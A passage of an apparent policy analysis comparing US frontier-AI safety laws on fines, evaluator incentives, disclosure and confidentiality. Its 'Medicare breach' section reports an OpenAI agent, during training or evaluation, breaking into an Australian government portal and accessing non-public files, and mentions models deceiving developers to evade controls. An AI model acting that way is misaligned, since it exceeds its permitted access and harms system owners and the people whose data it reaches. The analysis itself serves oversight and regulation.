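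New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the fine applies to. A fine could matter because of the publicity, but it is unlikely to outweigh the gain from releasing a major model on time. Penalizing developers for not following their frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less in them. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

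The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft could weaken developers' incentives further. Bot Mutiny reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which Hashim says would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators.

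Suppose this means, in the running example, that the government can block a model only if the probability of danger is above 0.8. An untested model has a 0.4 probability of being dangerous, so it goes on sale. Since release is already certain, the developer can't gain from evidence and would rather produce none, which leaves the regulator with a payoff of −3. The draft requires evaluations, but the outcome is the same if the evaluator uses a very weak test.

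Even a good compulsory test would help less than it does when the developer has to prove safety. A model that failed the stricter test S would have an 86% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator could block it. But the developer could add evidence that cleared some of the failed models just enough to bring the probability down to 80%. The regulator's payoff would be −1.74, compared with 0.36 if it could refuse any model it wasn't convinced was safe.

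The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Under both proposals the developer hires and pays the evaluator. Payment can't depend on the result, but a developer can still choose an evaluator known for asking few questions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Licensing in the FRONTIER Act sets a minimum standard, since Commerce has to approve the methods before a developer can hire anyone to use them.

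The FRONTIER Act also gives evaluators a reason to find problems. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a remedy that would have worked but that the developer didn't carry out. This could lead evaluators to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences, and their reports would then look much the same for safe and dangerous models. Commerce could order a second assessment to check the findings, which the bill allows at any time.

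### What developers have disclosed

The available reviews show large differences between companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by academic researchers, scored developers on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the indicators were harder and new companies were included. A total score can't show whether a regulator would learn what it needs, since a company could score well by documenting its data while revealing little about biological risks.

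Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 52%. The frameworks that SB 53 makes binding are therefore weak by this standard, although the criteria measure how well companies plan to manage risks as well as how much they disclose.

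Companies have a similar record on promises to governments. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed how closely 16 companies' public behaviour matched their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. Low scores may partly reflect work that companies kept private, which is reasonable for some security measures.

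These reviews mostly predate the laws, so they can't show whether compulsory disclosure works. They support the legislators' view, written into both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted the safety results published by Chinese developers and found that disclosure was much rarer still.

Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential. California must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, New York by the start of 2028 and Illinois by the start of 2029. Until then, outsiders can learn only about incidents that become public in other ways.

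### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after another incident. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox.

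OpenAI noticed nothing for roughly the first eight weeks of the delay. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, but requiring developers to monitor their agents, or to keep logs that an auditor can search, might have.

OpenAI then waited almost four more weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it meant to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies, but accepts that it should have shared its early findings. A 72-hour rule is meant to prevent this kind of delay, and even California's 15-day limit would have run out around the end of August.

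But SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report. Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The one category that requires neither injury nor large damage covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach might have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term.

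A report to an American agency might not have reached Australia anyway. California's and New York's laws let officials pass reports to certain other authorities, but neither requires a developer to notify a foreign government when its model has entered that government's systems. Australia was also slow to act on the email. Services Australia, the agency that received it, read it the next day, informed the country's cyber agency four days after that, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

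The breach also involved a model that was in training or under evaluation. System cards and release reports describe models that are about to go on sale, so they would not normally cover such a breach. The closest fit among existing American disclosures is the confidential summary of risks from internal use, which the developer sends to the state only every three months unless it sets another schedule.

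### Reasons for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else do the same. A description of the safeguards that stopped an attack could show attackers what to avoid, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Test results may also reveal to competitors how a company trains its models.

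The laws reflect most of these arguments. SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. The proposed FRONTIER Act would also protect methods for preventing risks. Under the bill, federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction they thought too broad, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days.

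Confidential reporting can lead a developer to disclose more as well as protecting its secrets. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator knows that the developer has a score. The developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible, but publishing the score costs it as much as losing 15 points. If developers hide every score below a cut-off *c*, the regulator assumes that a silent developer's score is *c*/2. At the cut-off, publishing and hiding are equally good:

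*c* − 15 = *c*/2

so *c* is 30. A confidential report that cost the developer only 5 points would lower the cut-off to 10. The regulator would then see the actual scores of many poor models that it would otherwise have had to guess.

The case for secrecy is weaker when the regulator can't act on what it learns. California's emergency office receives confidential summaries about internal use, but SB 53 doesn't let it stop a developer from using a model. Publication would at least let outside experts check the tests for mistakes, and let customers and employees respond. Confidentiality may also make it harder for an official who can't act on a danger to warn the public about it. Confidential reporting fits better with the FRONTIER Act, under which Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

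Illinois's redactions are the hardest to justify. The engrossed bill already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the state could receive them without publishing them. Most of the harms that justify a redaction come from publication. The main remaining risk is a leak from the state's systems. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the full report at the developer's offices, and the bill already lets developers require the same of their auditors.
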